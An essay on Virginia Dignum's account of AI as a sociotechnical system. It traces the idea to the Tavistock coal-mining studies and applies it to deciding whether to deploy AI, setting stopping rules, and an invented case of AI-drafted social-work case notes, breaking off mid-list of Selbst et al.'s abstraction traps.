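# AI as a Sociotechnical System: Dignum's Account and Its Use in Professional Practice

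## What Dignum means by calling AI a sociotechnical system

A sociotechnical system combines technology, people and social rules, and its results depend on all three. A bank's computers, for example, are useless without staff, customers and rules about who may sign for what. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, considers AI systems sociotechnical too. In her view, nobody can understand, design or judge an AI system by examining the software alone, and people are always responsible for what it does.

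Dignum came to this position from inside the field. She has worked in AI since the late 1980s, first for years as a developer and teacher and later as an academic, she said in a 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, a nonprofit for ethics in international affairs. Her technical research covers groups of programs that act alongside one another and people, and formal theories of how such groups organise themselves. She also advises governments. Her staff page, Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum*, lists the European Commission's expert group on AI and the United Nations' advisory body, among others.

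Dignum's thesis appears in four main texts and changes slightly between them. In the preface to her textbook *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she writes that AI applications are not responsible, and that the sociotechnical system around them must be. A few lines later she writes that people are responsible. These claims are not quite the same, because a sociotechnical system contains databases and office habits as well as people, and a database cannot answer a complaint. Dignum resolves the difference in two later papers, *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and a keynote that shares the textbook's title, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In both she assigns responsibility to the "social component" of the system, meaning the people and organisations in it. She also discusses power much more than she did in 2019. *The AI Paradox* (2026), a book for general readers,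 emphasises that people choose to build AI and could choose otherwise.

### The argument

Dignum argues largely by elimination. In the 2022 papers, she rejects several things people think AI is and concludes that it is a sociotechnical system.

Dignum first objects to two popular accounts of AI, one presenting it as the next routine step in digitisation and the other as a magical, all-knowing force that will solve every problem or destroy the world. She argues that people who believe either account conclude that they can do little about the risks. In the Carnegie Council interview she compares this attitude to the way people treat the weather, where they can only check the forecast and take an umbrella. She replies that AI is an artefact and that its makers have options, "starting with the option of not building it".

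In the same passages Dignum denies that AI is intelligent. A system can find cats in videos or cancer cells in scans, she writes, without knowing what either is, and she describes AI as a technology for automating "simple, lesser" tasks. That description is now outdated. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a review of her latest book, Tarnoff (2026) points to coding tools that are permanently changing how people write software, work that the technology industry tends to regard as the hardest a human can do. The sociotechnical thesis doesn't depend on Dignum's low estimate of AI, though, because a system that does difficult work still runs on data that somebody chose, for a purpose that somebody set.

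Journalists and officials often use "algorithm" as a synonym for AI. In response, Dignum has since 2019 compared an algorithm to a recipe, since both are sets of precise rules for reaching a result. A recipe can't make an apple pie by itself, and how the pie turns out depends as much on the apples and the baker as on the recipe. Her 2019 textbook extends the comparison to the choices developers make. A baker can buy organic apples or the cheapest ones on sale, and can hire a star cook or a beginner. Similarly, a developer can train a system on data that reflect the people it will serve or on whatever was free to download, and can assemble a diverse team or pay anonymous online workers as little as possible to label the data.

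The apple pie comparison is better than it first looks, because in machine learning the ingredients determine part of the recipe. The system derives its rules for sorting cases from examples rather than from a programmer, as Dignum explains in the same chapter. Whoever picks the examples is also picking the rules, usually without seeing them. The comparison works less well after deployment, because a pie is finished when it leaves the kitchen, whereas the effects of an AI system depend heavily on the office, hospital or school that uses it. Dignum does list deployment, testing and evaluation among the things that determine the result, but a reader who remembers only the ingredients will think mostly about data.

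Finally, Dignum rejects the idea that AI runs by itself. She draws on Kate Crawford's 2021 book *The Atlas of AI*, which traces the technology back to the mines that supply its hardware, the warehouses where people work to the pace of automated systems, and the low-paid workers who classify data by hand. An image classifier works only as long as enough people collect, label and maintain what it needs, so Dignum calls its autonomy "misleading". She returned to this point when the Vatican published a document on AI in 2026, complaining to the Carnegie Council that the document gave very little space to data workers and people harmed by AI.

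From this, Dignum concludes that a description of an AI system has to include the people who build, use and control it. She writes that the artefact cannot be separated from its ecosystem "when considering effects and the governance thereof", so her claim depends on the purpose of the description. An engineer who wants to make a program run faster can ignore the welfare office that uses it, but anyone who wants to know how the program affects people on welfare, or who has to set rules for it, must consider the office too. This offers an answer to those who accept her reasoning but object that the AI is only the software and the rest is its surroundings, just as a car needs roads and mechanics but is not itself a transport system.

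### Power, participation and access

Dignum's boldest claim in the 2022 papers is that AI is "mostly about the structures of power, participation and access to technology". She is asking who can influence which decisions get automated, whose data, knowledge and resources the system learns from, and who sets the terms of the relationship between the people who decide and the people who live with the results.

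Organisations that look for something to automate tend to start from the records they already hold. As Dignum describes it, they treat problems they have data on as ones they can address and disregard the rest. For example, a city might log every suspicion of benefit fraud but keep no record of residents who never claim the benefits they are entitled to. It could build a model for fraud quite easily, but it would have no data to train one for unclaimed benefits, so that problem would never reach the agenda. The people who chose years ago what to record would in effect have made fraud the priority, without any official having to decide that it matters more.

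The concentration of datasets in a few institutions makes this worse. In her lecture slides *AI: Responsibility in a Changing World*, Dignum cites a 2022 Mozilla report that linked half of all datasets to 12 institutions. Readers can infer little from this figure about any particular hospital or school, but it gives some substance to her complaint that a very small group makes choices for everyone else.

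"Mostly" is still a strong word. On a modest reading, it means that an account of AI that leaves out power is incomplete, which the argument so far supports well. On a more ambitious reading, it means that power explains more about what AI does than the technology does. Supporting that would require comparing the same technology under different arrangements of power, or different technologies under the same one, and Dignum offers no such comparisons in these texts. Yorke-Smith (2020), a computer scientist at Delft, reviewed the textbook favourably but wished for a set of case studies to illustrate its principles, which would help here too.

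*The AI Paradox*, published by Princeton University Press in February 2026, brings the argument to a wider public. Dignum builds the book from eight paradoxes, one per chapter: AI, agreement, intelligence, justice, regulation, power, superintelligence and solution. The AI paradox is that the more AI can do, the more it highlights what is irreplaceable in human intelligence. The agreement paradox is that studying AI makes it harder to agree on a definition, and the solution paradox is that technological fixes often create further problems. The superintelligence paradox is that trying to build a machine that surpasses humans leads back to human cooperation, where she thinks superintelligence already exists.

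In a blog post also called *The AI Paradox* (2026), Dignum explains that she chose paradoxes because predictions about AI age badly. She also applies her view to fairness, writing that "justice is not a statistical property." A developer can reduce a system's measurable bias, but the system can still produce unjust outcomes if its design ignores historical inequality or the circumstances in which people will encounter it. She doubts that superintelligent machines are the most urgent threat. She worries more about people who treat AI as an autonomous decision-maker and so give up their own responsibility.

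The book combines the claim that AI systems are human-made arrangements which people can change with the claim that machines will never fully replace certain human traits. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second. Tarnoff does so in part, though he also doubts that people can steer large language models as readily as they steer a car.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers applied the term "sociotechnical system" to coal mining long before anyone applied it to AI. A group of therapists and researchers founded the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London in 1946. Mumford, a British scholar of the movement, writes in the history *Socio-Technical Design* that many of them had helped soldiers recover from the war and believed the same techniques could improve industrial work. Britain had just nationalised its coal industry, which was doing poorly. Output was not keeping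 pace with mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent.

The decisive observation came by chance in 1949, when Ken Bamforth, a trainee at the institute and a former miner, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls his excitement at what Bamforth reported. In most of the pit, mechanisation had brought the "longwall" method. Large numbers of men worked along one long coal face, each with a single task, while supervisors coordinated them from outside and increasingly by coercion. In a new seam, the Haighmoor, the miners had organised themselves into small groups that took on the whole cycle of work, swapped roles and shifts among themselves, and needed hardly any supervision. Absenteeism and accidents were low there, and productivity was high.

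Trist and Bamforth published their analysis of the longwall method in 1951. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, the new technique had broken up the social structure of the workers it was supposed to benefit. The Haighmoor seam was modern and mechanised but had a different organisation and better results. This showed that the organisation was a choice, although engineers had assumed that the machine determined it. Trist proposed that researchers treat a workplace as a social and a technical system at once, and look for the best match between the two. Later writers called this joint optimisation.

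The comparison has a weakness as evidence. The Haighmoor was a new seam, and the miners could work it in the new way only because roof control had improved, so some of the difference in accidents and output may have come from the rock. The programme that grew out of the studies also fared poorly in the long run. It spread through Scandinavia and beyond, and Sweden alone had between 500 and 1,000 work-improvement projects by 1973, but Mumford concludes that few of the corporate efforts of that decade had lasting success. Managers found bureaucracy safer. That record may be relevant to anyone who now proposes to redesign an organisation around an AI system.

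Philosophers of technology later turned the idea into a set of definitions. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, adopt a proposal that such systems consist of technologies, human agents and institutions. An institution here is a social rule, formal or informal, that enables or limits what people do, rather than an organisation such as a court or a university. The right to appeal against a benefits decision is an institution in this sense, and so is an unwritten understanding in an office that nobody contradicts the computer. The office itself is an organisation that works under both rules.

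Dignum also uses the term "stakeholder", which she defines broadly on purpose to cover anyone who affects an AI system or is affected by it, including people who never use it. In her 2019 textbook, the people who should discuss the purpose of AI include researchers, manufacturers, policymakers, users and everyone the systems affect indirectly. The early coal studies had a narrower scope and dealt chiefly with the people who did the work. The subject of a credit score or a medical prediction usually has no role in the lender or clinic, but has far more reason to care how it works than a mine's customers had to care how the miners arranged their shifts.

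EU and US officials have since adopted this vocabulary. Their joint terminology for AI, which Kudina and van de Poel quote, describes AI as inherently a sociotechnical system, "constituted by diverse social, political, economic, cultural and technological factors". The terminology imposes no obligations, but professionals can use it to show that questions about staffing or appeal routes are relevant in a meeting about software.

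### Two views that Dignum rejects

Dignum considers AI systems tools but insists that they are never neutral, contrary to the common view that they are good or bad according to who uses them. In the 2022 papers she calls them "fundamentally tools", under the full control and responsibility of their owners or users. In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), she lists the human decisions that every system reflects: which data its makers collect, whose interests they put first, what they optimise and which trade-offs they accept.

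The two statements are consistent if "tool" is about who is responsible and "neutral" is about whether design matters. A form with two boxes for marital status is a tool whoever uses it, but its design still makes some families hard to record. However, if the maker's choices shape what the user can see and do, the user does not have "full control", and the maker must share the responsibility. Dignum accepts this when she writes of chains of responsibility that link a system's behaviour to the people behind it.

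Dignum argues that the artefact is not what needs to be ethical, trustworthy or responsible. A view more popular among engineers treats ethics as a property of the model, so that a developer can test a system for fairness, as they would test a kettle for electrical safety, and then ship it. Kudina and van de Poel's example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to find possible welfare fraud makes Dignum's position persuasive.

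Suppose the agency wants the algorithm to be fair. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and they conflict. One may require that innocent people in every group have the same risk of being falsely flagged, while another requires that a flag be equally reliable for every group. An imperfect system generally cannot satisfy both when fraud rates differ between groups. To choose a measure, the agency has to know which kind of unfairness is most likely in its own work and who would suffer most from it, and it cannot determine this from the model alone.

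Now suppose it has chosen well. Two welfare offices could run the same algorithm, with the same fairness score, and still treat people very differently. In one, a flag starts a conversation in which the caseworker may set the flag aside and the claimant can bring further evidence, and an independent body hears appeals. In the other, a flag stops the payment, the caseworker has a target for fraud cases, and the letter gives no address for objections. The fair algorithm does not make the second office fair. The offices differ in the behaviour of civil servants, the political climate and the internal rules, the factors Kudina and van de Poel name, and a test of the model would not reveal any of them.

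The model still matters. Kudina and van de Poel say that fairness depends partly on the algorithm, and a sufficiently bad one would produce unfair results in even the most conscientious office. Dignum's blunt sentence can suggest otherwise, but elsewhere in the same paper she asks that systems be able to explain their decisions, and calls technical requirements for trustworthy AI "necessary but not sufficient". The defensible version of her view is that a model can fail an ethical test by itself, but passing one depends on more than the model.

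### An invented example: case notes by machine

In this invented case, a municipality employs sixty social workers who visit families and write up each visit, often in the evening. To save them time, it buys a speech-to-text tool. The social worker records the visit on a phone, and the tool transcribes the conversation and drafts a case note under the department's usual headings. She reads the draft, corrects it, signs it and adds it to the family's file. The company that sells the tool is the provider, the party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The municipality is the deployer, the party that uses the system in its own work.

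A mother tells a social worker that some evenings she can't cope with both children at once. The draft reads, "Mother reports that she is unable to cope with the children." The social worker is on her fourth visit of the day, the sentence looks about right to her, and she signs. Eight months later, a colleague who has never met the family copies the sentence into a report for the family court.

The transcript behind that note may have been perfect, but the summary left out the qualification. A tired reader let the omission pass and signed the draft, which made it a record the court had reason to trust. The mother has never used the tool, and nobody has told her she could ask to see what it wrote.

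## Deciding whether to use AI at all, and when to stop

The municipality in the case-notes example had a real problem, with social workers writing up visits in the evening, but it went straight to a product. Dignum would say that it skipped question zero, her name for the question of whether to use AI here at all, and who decides. She gives the fullest wording on her blog, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She writes that before people ask how to use AI, they should ask "why use AI here?" and above all "for what purpose?" They should examine the need before the tool, and should not adopt a technology simply because it exists or because there is market demand for it. In her lecture slides, she asks more bluntly whether the system should be built at all, and she wants marginalised people to have a voice in the answer.

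In her 2022 keynote, Dignum argues that organisations must answer for what an AI application does and also "for their own decision of using AI in a given application context". A hospital that buys a system for sorting patients, for example, must explain why it decided to use one, as well as show that the system performed as advertised.

HHAI's *Question Zero* (2026), a workshop that Dignum co-organised, asks what conditions would have to hold before anyone could responsibly use AI on a given problem. This is better than a yes-or-no question, which people stop asking once somebody says yes. Conditions can lapse, so the organisers also invited papers on withdrawal and rollback. They claim that many AI failures come from premature or unjustified decisions to apply AI, rather than from technical limits.

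### Two ways to skip the question

Organisations that choose problems because they have data on them, like the city that looks for benefit fraud but overlooks unclaimed benefits, have in effect settled question zero without considering it. They can make this error even when nobody is training a model. A social work department probably knows from timesheets how many hours its staff spend on notes, but may have no idea how often those notes misrepresent a family. Saving hours then becomes the purpose of the project because the department can count them.

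The other error is to treat AI as inevitable. Dignum's comparison of AI with the weather is mainly a complaint about decision-makers. She told the Carnegie Council that policymakers who see AI as something that happens to them deal only with its consequences. She also pointed out that money invested in AI is money not invested in something else, a cost that is easy to overlook if the investment seems inevitable.

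She is right about most purchases, but the argument gets weaker as the scale grows. No municipality can prevent speech recognition from existing, and a firm that refuses to automate may lose customers to one that does. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe the same problem among the leading AI companies, each of which can slow itself down but not the others. Such competition makes it harder to say no, but not impossible. Suppliers also add AI functions to software their customers already own, so no purchase prompts anyone to ask question zero. An organisation can deal with this by asking it before anyone switches on a new function.

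In *Question Zero for Explainability and Vice Versa*, Tucker (2026) applies the question to the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, which he describes as "AI first". He argues that explaining a decision to adopt AI can reveal the alternatives people ruled out.

### A procedure

An organisation can work through question zero in five steps, which combine Dignum's question with other researchers' proposals.

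1. State the problem without mentioning AI. "We need an AI assistant for case notes" describes a purchase. "Social workers finish their notes at nine in the evening" describes a problem, and leaves open what would solve it.

2. Compare remedies that don't involve AI, and measure the present human process. *GreenZ* (2026), a design framework, does this for a proposed AI feature that would help health coordinators sort intake notes. Fixed rules could not do the job, because clinical language varies too much, but better default settings on the screen might do part of it. The advice is to try those first, which also provides a baseline. Reviewers can easily neglect this step. In the interview guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the question about non-AI alternatives is an optional one, for interviewers to ask if time permits.

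3. Ask who gains and who bears the errors. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, separate the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. One person can be all three. The arrangement to look out for is one in which the people exposed to the errors depend on a decision in which they have no say.

4. Name who may say no. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person who can stop a system, as opposed to recommending that somebody stop it, and who has something to lose by failing to act. They regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as no more than a claim. They wrote mainly about companies that build frontier AI, but they put the same questions to hospitals and factories that use it.

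5. Fix in advance the measurements that would end the project. In *From Responsible AI to Custodianship of AI* (2025), Dignum calls for clear "pause/stop" criteria and for a risk assessment before deployment. *GreenZ* has a concrete rule: if coordinators override more than 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions after a 90-day pilot, the team reviews the feature for removal or replacement. The rule has a number and a date, which is more than most have. Unfortunately, coordinators too busy to check anything would override almost nothing, and a useless feature would pass. Somebody also has to check a sample of the suggestions that staff accepted.

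Dignum might dislike seeing her question turned into a five-step checklist, since in the custodianship post she complains that companies have reduced "responsible AI" to checklists and branding. A team that has already signed the contract can complete all five steps without reconsidering whether to use AI. As a useful test, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

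### Why organisations cancel systems, and why so late

Governments have cancelled many automated systems, which is evidence that their use is not inevitable. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They searched public sources and asked experts for examples, then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people. They included any technical system that helps or replaces human decision-making, so some of the systems were much simpler than current AI.

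In 31 of the 61 cases, public bodies stopped the system only after putting it into use. They stopped nine after a pilot and three during development, and the other 18 were advance bans or moratoria, many on facial recognition. Most cases had several causes. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 cancellations, criticism or protest by civil society to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to 13.

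These figures support the HHAI organisers' claim only in part. A system that doesn't work has a technical limit, even if it has other problems too. But launching it without checking whether it works is a decision, and a pilot with a baseline could have exposed many such failures earlier. For example, police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outsiders to review a crime-prediction system during its trial, and the review informed the decision not to adopt it. Australia's automated system for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews and press coverage, while recipients had to prove they did not owe the money.

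Stopping is difficult partly because organisations reorganise around a system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended in abandonment at the time of writing. Most of these algorithms were abandoned after deployment and by the owner's choice. Court cases took years, and lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on theirs. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry, so Johnson and colleagues advise owners to budget for a back-up plan from the start. They also found that most owners never revisited the decisions an abandoned algorithm had already influenced.

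*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), on AI in public systems, offers a further explanation: basic questions, such as whether an agency has qualified people to review the output, often come up only after a pilot has begun. By then, the agency has committed money and reversing the decision would be politically awkward.

All this evidence overrepresents public failures. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) reports that fewer than 5 per cent of entries in the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI incidents, involve abandonment. It also includes practitioners' accounts of projects that ended less publicly. One team gave up on a tool for identifying high-risk labour operations while still defining the problem, and another project ended at data collection. Nobody can calculate failure rates for AI systems from such collections, because they leave out most systems that people kept without complaint.

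### Warnings that people had already heard

Past technological disasters help explain why a stopping rule must be in place before it is needed. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reviewed disasters such as Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identified six recurring problems: underestimated risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppressed bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators. In many of these cases, someone already knew about the danger. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching Challenger in the cold, but the launch went ahead.

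The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank is a closer parallel to an AI pilot. When an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A team whose AI tool exceeds the agreed error limit will be similarly tempted to change what counts as an error. Kroll and colleagues conclude that letting people raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. They also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality.

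Kroll and colleagues worked backwards from disasters, so their review can't show how many organisations ignored similar warnings without a disaster following. But it does show how organisations come to discount warnings, which is enough to justify writing the limit down early.

### The cost of saying no

Dignum writes a lot about needless automation but hardly anything about the real harm of withholding a tool that works. Redden and colleagues, who have little reason to favour the technology, accept that better use of data can make public services more efficient and benefit the people who use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. An official who rejects every AI proposal will have a similarly clean record, because nobody campaigns for a system that doesn't exist and the people it would have helped never find out.

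People also make mistakes without AI. A social worker who writes her notes from memory at nine in the evening can leave out the words "some evenings." The right comparison is between the notes she writes herself and the notes she signs after the tool has drafted them.

Suppose the sixty social workers each make ten visits a week, producing 600 notes, and 5 per cent of the notes they write themselves seriously distort what a family said. With the tool, the rate might fall to 3 per cent or rise to 8. The department can launch the tool for everyone, refuse it, or try it with ten social workers for 12 weeks and then launch or drop it depending on the result. Suppose also that if the department launches a bad tool, it takes 35 weeks to notice, roughly the eight months that passed in the original example. The table shows how many more distorted notes each choice would produce over those 35 weeks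 than the best choice would.

| Choice | If the tool is good (3%) | If the tool is bad (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch for everyone | 0 | 630 |
| Try with ten social workers, then decide | 120 | 36 |
| Refuse | 420 | 0 |

A trial produces the fewest expected distortions for anyone who thinks the chance that the tool is good is between about 11 and 83 per cent, although it is never the best choice in hindsight. That range probably covers most honest people who haven't tested the tool. Below it, refusing at once makes sense, and above it, launching at once does. The harm from refusing grows every week, and AI tools can improve within months, so a refusal should have a review date, just as an approval should have a stopping rule.

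The table leaves out working time. If the tool saves twenty minutes a note, a 12-week trial delays 2,000 hours of savings for the other fifty social workers. The department should count those hours, but in a separate column from the distortions, because the saved time benefits the staff and the municipality, while the distortions affect families. Families benefit from the saved time only if the department uses some of it for them.

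### The case notes again

The municipality could now start over. Its problem is that social workers write notes late, when they are tired. It might shorten the template, stop asking for the same information twice or set aside an hour for writing after each block of visits. One team could try these changes while another tries the tool. With the families' consent, both teams would record their visits so that a reviewer could compare the notes with what people said. The reviewer could do the same for notes written in the old way, which would replace the invented 5 per cent with a real baseline.

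The head of social work would have the power to stop the trial, because the manager who bought the tool has an interest in its success. Twenty notes would be too few for a stopping rule, since at a 5 per cent error rate only one would be bad on average. In a sample of 400 signed notes, a reviewer would expect about 12 serious distortions from the good tool, 20 from the old process and 32 from the bad tool. The department could therefore agree to stop if the reviewer finds more than 20, and define what counts as serious before the trial. Chance could still push a good tool over the limit, but a mistaken stop would do less harm than another eight months of bad notes.

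The department should also switch the tool off for a day during the trial, to see whether anyone still has a workable way to write notes without it. It should mark every note the tool drafts, because if the department ever stops using the tool, someone will have to find and check those notes, and some may already be in a court file.

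## Describing the institutions, language and material resources around the system

From a trial, the municipality could learn how often the note-taking tool distorts what families say, but not why, or whether a better tool would help if nothing else in the department changed. To find that out, the department has to describe what surrounds the tool, which people who run AI systems haven't necessarily done. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) asked people who build and manage machine learning models in the financial industry to draw the key steps of their work. The resulting map ran from experiments through deployment to monitoring. Dobbe and Wolters note that it covers hardware, software, inputs and outputs, but leaves out stakeholders, institutions, how staff reach decisions and the final outcomes. All their cases relied on the same outside company, and the study predates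 the spread of generative AI, so other industries may do better.

### Five building blocks

In *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) sort engineered things by what they need to work. An aircraft tyre works without an operator, an aeroplane needs a pilot, and civil aviation needs pilots and air-traffic controllers as well as licences, insurance and laws. They use the term "sociotechnical system" only for the third kind, whose building blocks are technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning social rules.

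A technology is a physical object together with the function people designed it for. Kroes and colleagues add that it comes with a plan for its use, which a manual usually sets out. In the case-notes example, the instruction to put the phone on the table between the speakers is therefore as much a part of the technology as the phone is.

Human agents are the people who act in the system or use it. Some perform a task that an engineer could in principle automate, as an autopilot replaces a pilot. Automating the passengers would make no sense, because the system exists to carry them. People inside the system also redesign it as they work. For example, a social worker might, without asking anyone, start summing up aloud at the end of each visit because the tool then drafts better notes.

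Kudina and van de Poel summarise two blocks that van de Poel added for AI in 2020. An artificial agent is a non-human component that adapts itself to its environment but has no intentions. A technical rule regulates how artificial agents interact with one another and with other technologies, much as institutions regulate people. Van de Poel thought AI needed these blocks because older systems could learn only through people. If claimants misunderstand a form, an official has to notice and rewrite it, whereas a spam filter that retrains on deleted messages changes without anyone rewriting it. The filter also does not respond to disapproval or social norms, so its designers have to code its limits.

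The additions suit some AI systems better than others. Many language models stay the same between updates, so a note-taking tool built on one would strictly count as an ordinary technology for most of the year. Language models also blur the line between the two kinds of rule, since a provider can write an office guideline into a model's instructions in plain English. "Do not speculate about a diagnosis" could then apply to both the social worker and the tool. The social worker can ask what counts as speculation, or break the rule for a good reason and explain why, whereas the tool may follow it hundreds of times and then fail in an unusual case without anyone noticing. If the department revises the guideline, someone also has to update the instructions, which is a practical reason to list the two separately. Dobbe and Wolters point out that van de Poel gives no empirical grounding for his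 account, so the five blocks are best used as a checklist.

### Three places to look

An investigator can use the blocks to classify what she has found, but not to decide where to search, and language doesn't clearly belong in any of them. It helps to search the institutional, linguistic and material surroundings in turn. The three overlap, so a heading in a template can be a rule, a piece of language and a database field. She can file it under the category where someone would have to fix it.

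The division into institutions, language and material resources is an analytic tool and not Dignum's own. In *A sociotechnical perspective for the future of AI*, Sartori and Theodorou (2022) report her 2019 definition, in which the technical part of an AI system is the code and any data. The social part is the stakeholders responsible for the system and the society in which it operates. Dignum does write about what organisations choose to record, and about the mines and data workers behind the technology. On language, she objects mainly to the words people use about AI, such as "algorithm" and "autonomy". Other researchers have studied the words that AI systems put into professional records.

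Law is the easiest part of the institutional surroundings to find. It determines what a case note must contain, who may read it and whether a family can have it corrected. Professional codes add duties, while budgets and targets determine how much time is available to fulfil them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied these pressures in a report on transcription tools in social work. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. They treated the tools as changing workload, risk and accountability as well as speeding up note-taking, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* attributes the wide adoption they found to financial pressure, staff shortages and administrative burdens.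 Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that councils' assessments put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. Social workers remained fully accountable for their use of the tools despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026).

Thirty-nine interviews can't establish how common this combination is, but any department can check for it. A tool that saves 20 minutes on each of ten weekly notes frees 200 minutes a week. If the department then adds two 90-minute visits a week, travel included, the social worker has only 20 extra minutes to check the drafts she answers for.

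Kudina and van de Poel draw their idea of institutions from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, whose grammar of rules is useful for writing institutions down. A complete rule states whom it applies to, what they must, may or must not do, under which conditions, and what happens otherwise. "Social workers must sign each note by the day after the visit, or their manager will ask why" is complete. "Social workers must check each draft carefully" lacks a consequence, so it is the more likely of the two to be neglected on a busy evening. Habits are rarely written down, so somebody has to watch people work or ask them what they do when they are behind.

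The language around a system includes the headings in its templates, which set the categories before anyone speaks. The mother's remark about difficult evenings reads as a danger to the children under "Risks" and as a parent's request for help under "Support requested". A department whose template has only the "Risks" heading has chosen the first reading for every family.

The drafted sentences then change the record further. Researchers have started to compare AI drafts with the notes clinicians sign, and a social work department could copy their methods. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) uses 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections to find places where a clinician replaced an everyday expression with its clinical equivalent. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*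 (2026) examines how clinicians change hedges, the words that mark a statement as uncertain. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) measures how much stigmatising language clinicians remove from the drafts and how much they add, which matters because a human editor can make a note worse.

The choice of model can matter too. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made versions that differed only in gender, and had language models summarise them. Local Government Lawyer reports that Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to omit or play down similar needs in women. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reports that Meta's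 Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models date from 2024, and Rickman compared texts rather than the care people received. Still, two departments with identical staff and templates could produce different records because they bought different products.

Tools also work better for some speakers than for others. Markl (2025) writes in *Defining language and managing its use* that language technologies favour majority groups within dominant languages, while their designers ignore most of the world's languages and the common practice of mixing several in one conversation. The subtitle of *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) calls for multilingual recordings of real clinical conversations. A department could compare the languages and dialects its staff hear on visits with those in which the provider has tested the tool. When families speak an untested language or dialect,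 social workers will either spend longer on corrections or stop using the tool for those families, and a department-wide average would hide both.

The name people give the tool can also mislead them. "Assistant" suggests a junior colleague who understands the case and would ask if something were unclear. "Speech-to-text" suggests a transcript, although the tool dropped "some evenings" when it wrote the summary. Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024), in *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI*, warn against phrases such as "this robot will solve problem X" and "98% accurate". A tool that gets 98 per cent of words right will still get 60 wrong in a 3,000-word conversation, and "some" could be one of them. Their warning is based on project work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and not on an experiment about how names affect trust. Calling the tool a drafting tool and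 labelling its output as a draft is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort.

**Material surroundings.** The records software may matter more than the model. A colleague who reads a signed note eight months later can check it by listening to ten seconds of audio, but only if the software has kept the recording. Years of recordings from people's homes would be a serious privacy risk, though, so the department might decide to keep only the passages behind important statements. The phones matter too, since a microphone that works well in an office may not pick up speech clearly when a child is crying.

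The tool is often built on a foundation model, a large general model that other companies use to build products. Parker (2025) notes in *Transcribing trust* that newer foundation models now power speech recognition in tools that British public bodies use. The municipality may therefore depend on a company it has no contract with, and an update to that company's model could suddenly change the style of the municipality's case notes.

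AI also uses data, labour, energy, land and water, as Markl points out. Six hundred notes a week are too few to affect where anyone builds a data centre, though a contract for a national health service might. The use of labour is more relevant here. Steen and colleagues mention the unseen workers who collect and clean data, and social workers may join them without realising it. If the contract lets the provider train its models on corrected drafts, sixty social workers will be preparing training data every evening, and that data will include families' words.

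### Five ways to leave out too much

Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest. This abstraction makes software reusable. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five "traps" that abstraction leads people into when they want a system to be fair. They suggest checking the traps in reverse order, so that the question of whether to build anything comes first.

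The solutionism trap is the failure to see that the best remedy may not involve technology. A court that wants to jail fewer people before trial could commission a risk score, or it could presume release for anyone charged with a non-violent offence. A designer who starts from the score and adds context will never arrive at the presumption of release. Dignum's question zero guards against the same mistake.

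People fall into the ripple effect trap when they ignore how a technology changes existing behaviour and values. When two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, the machines became a resource in a power struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could manage them and interpret the results. In the case-notes example, a mother who sees a phone recording her may stop admitting that she has bad evenings, so even accurate notes would record a less honest conversation.

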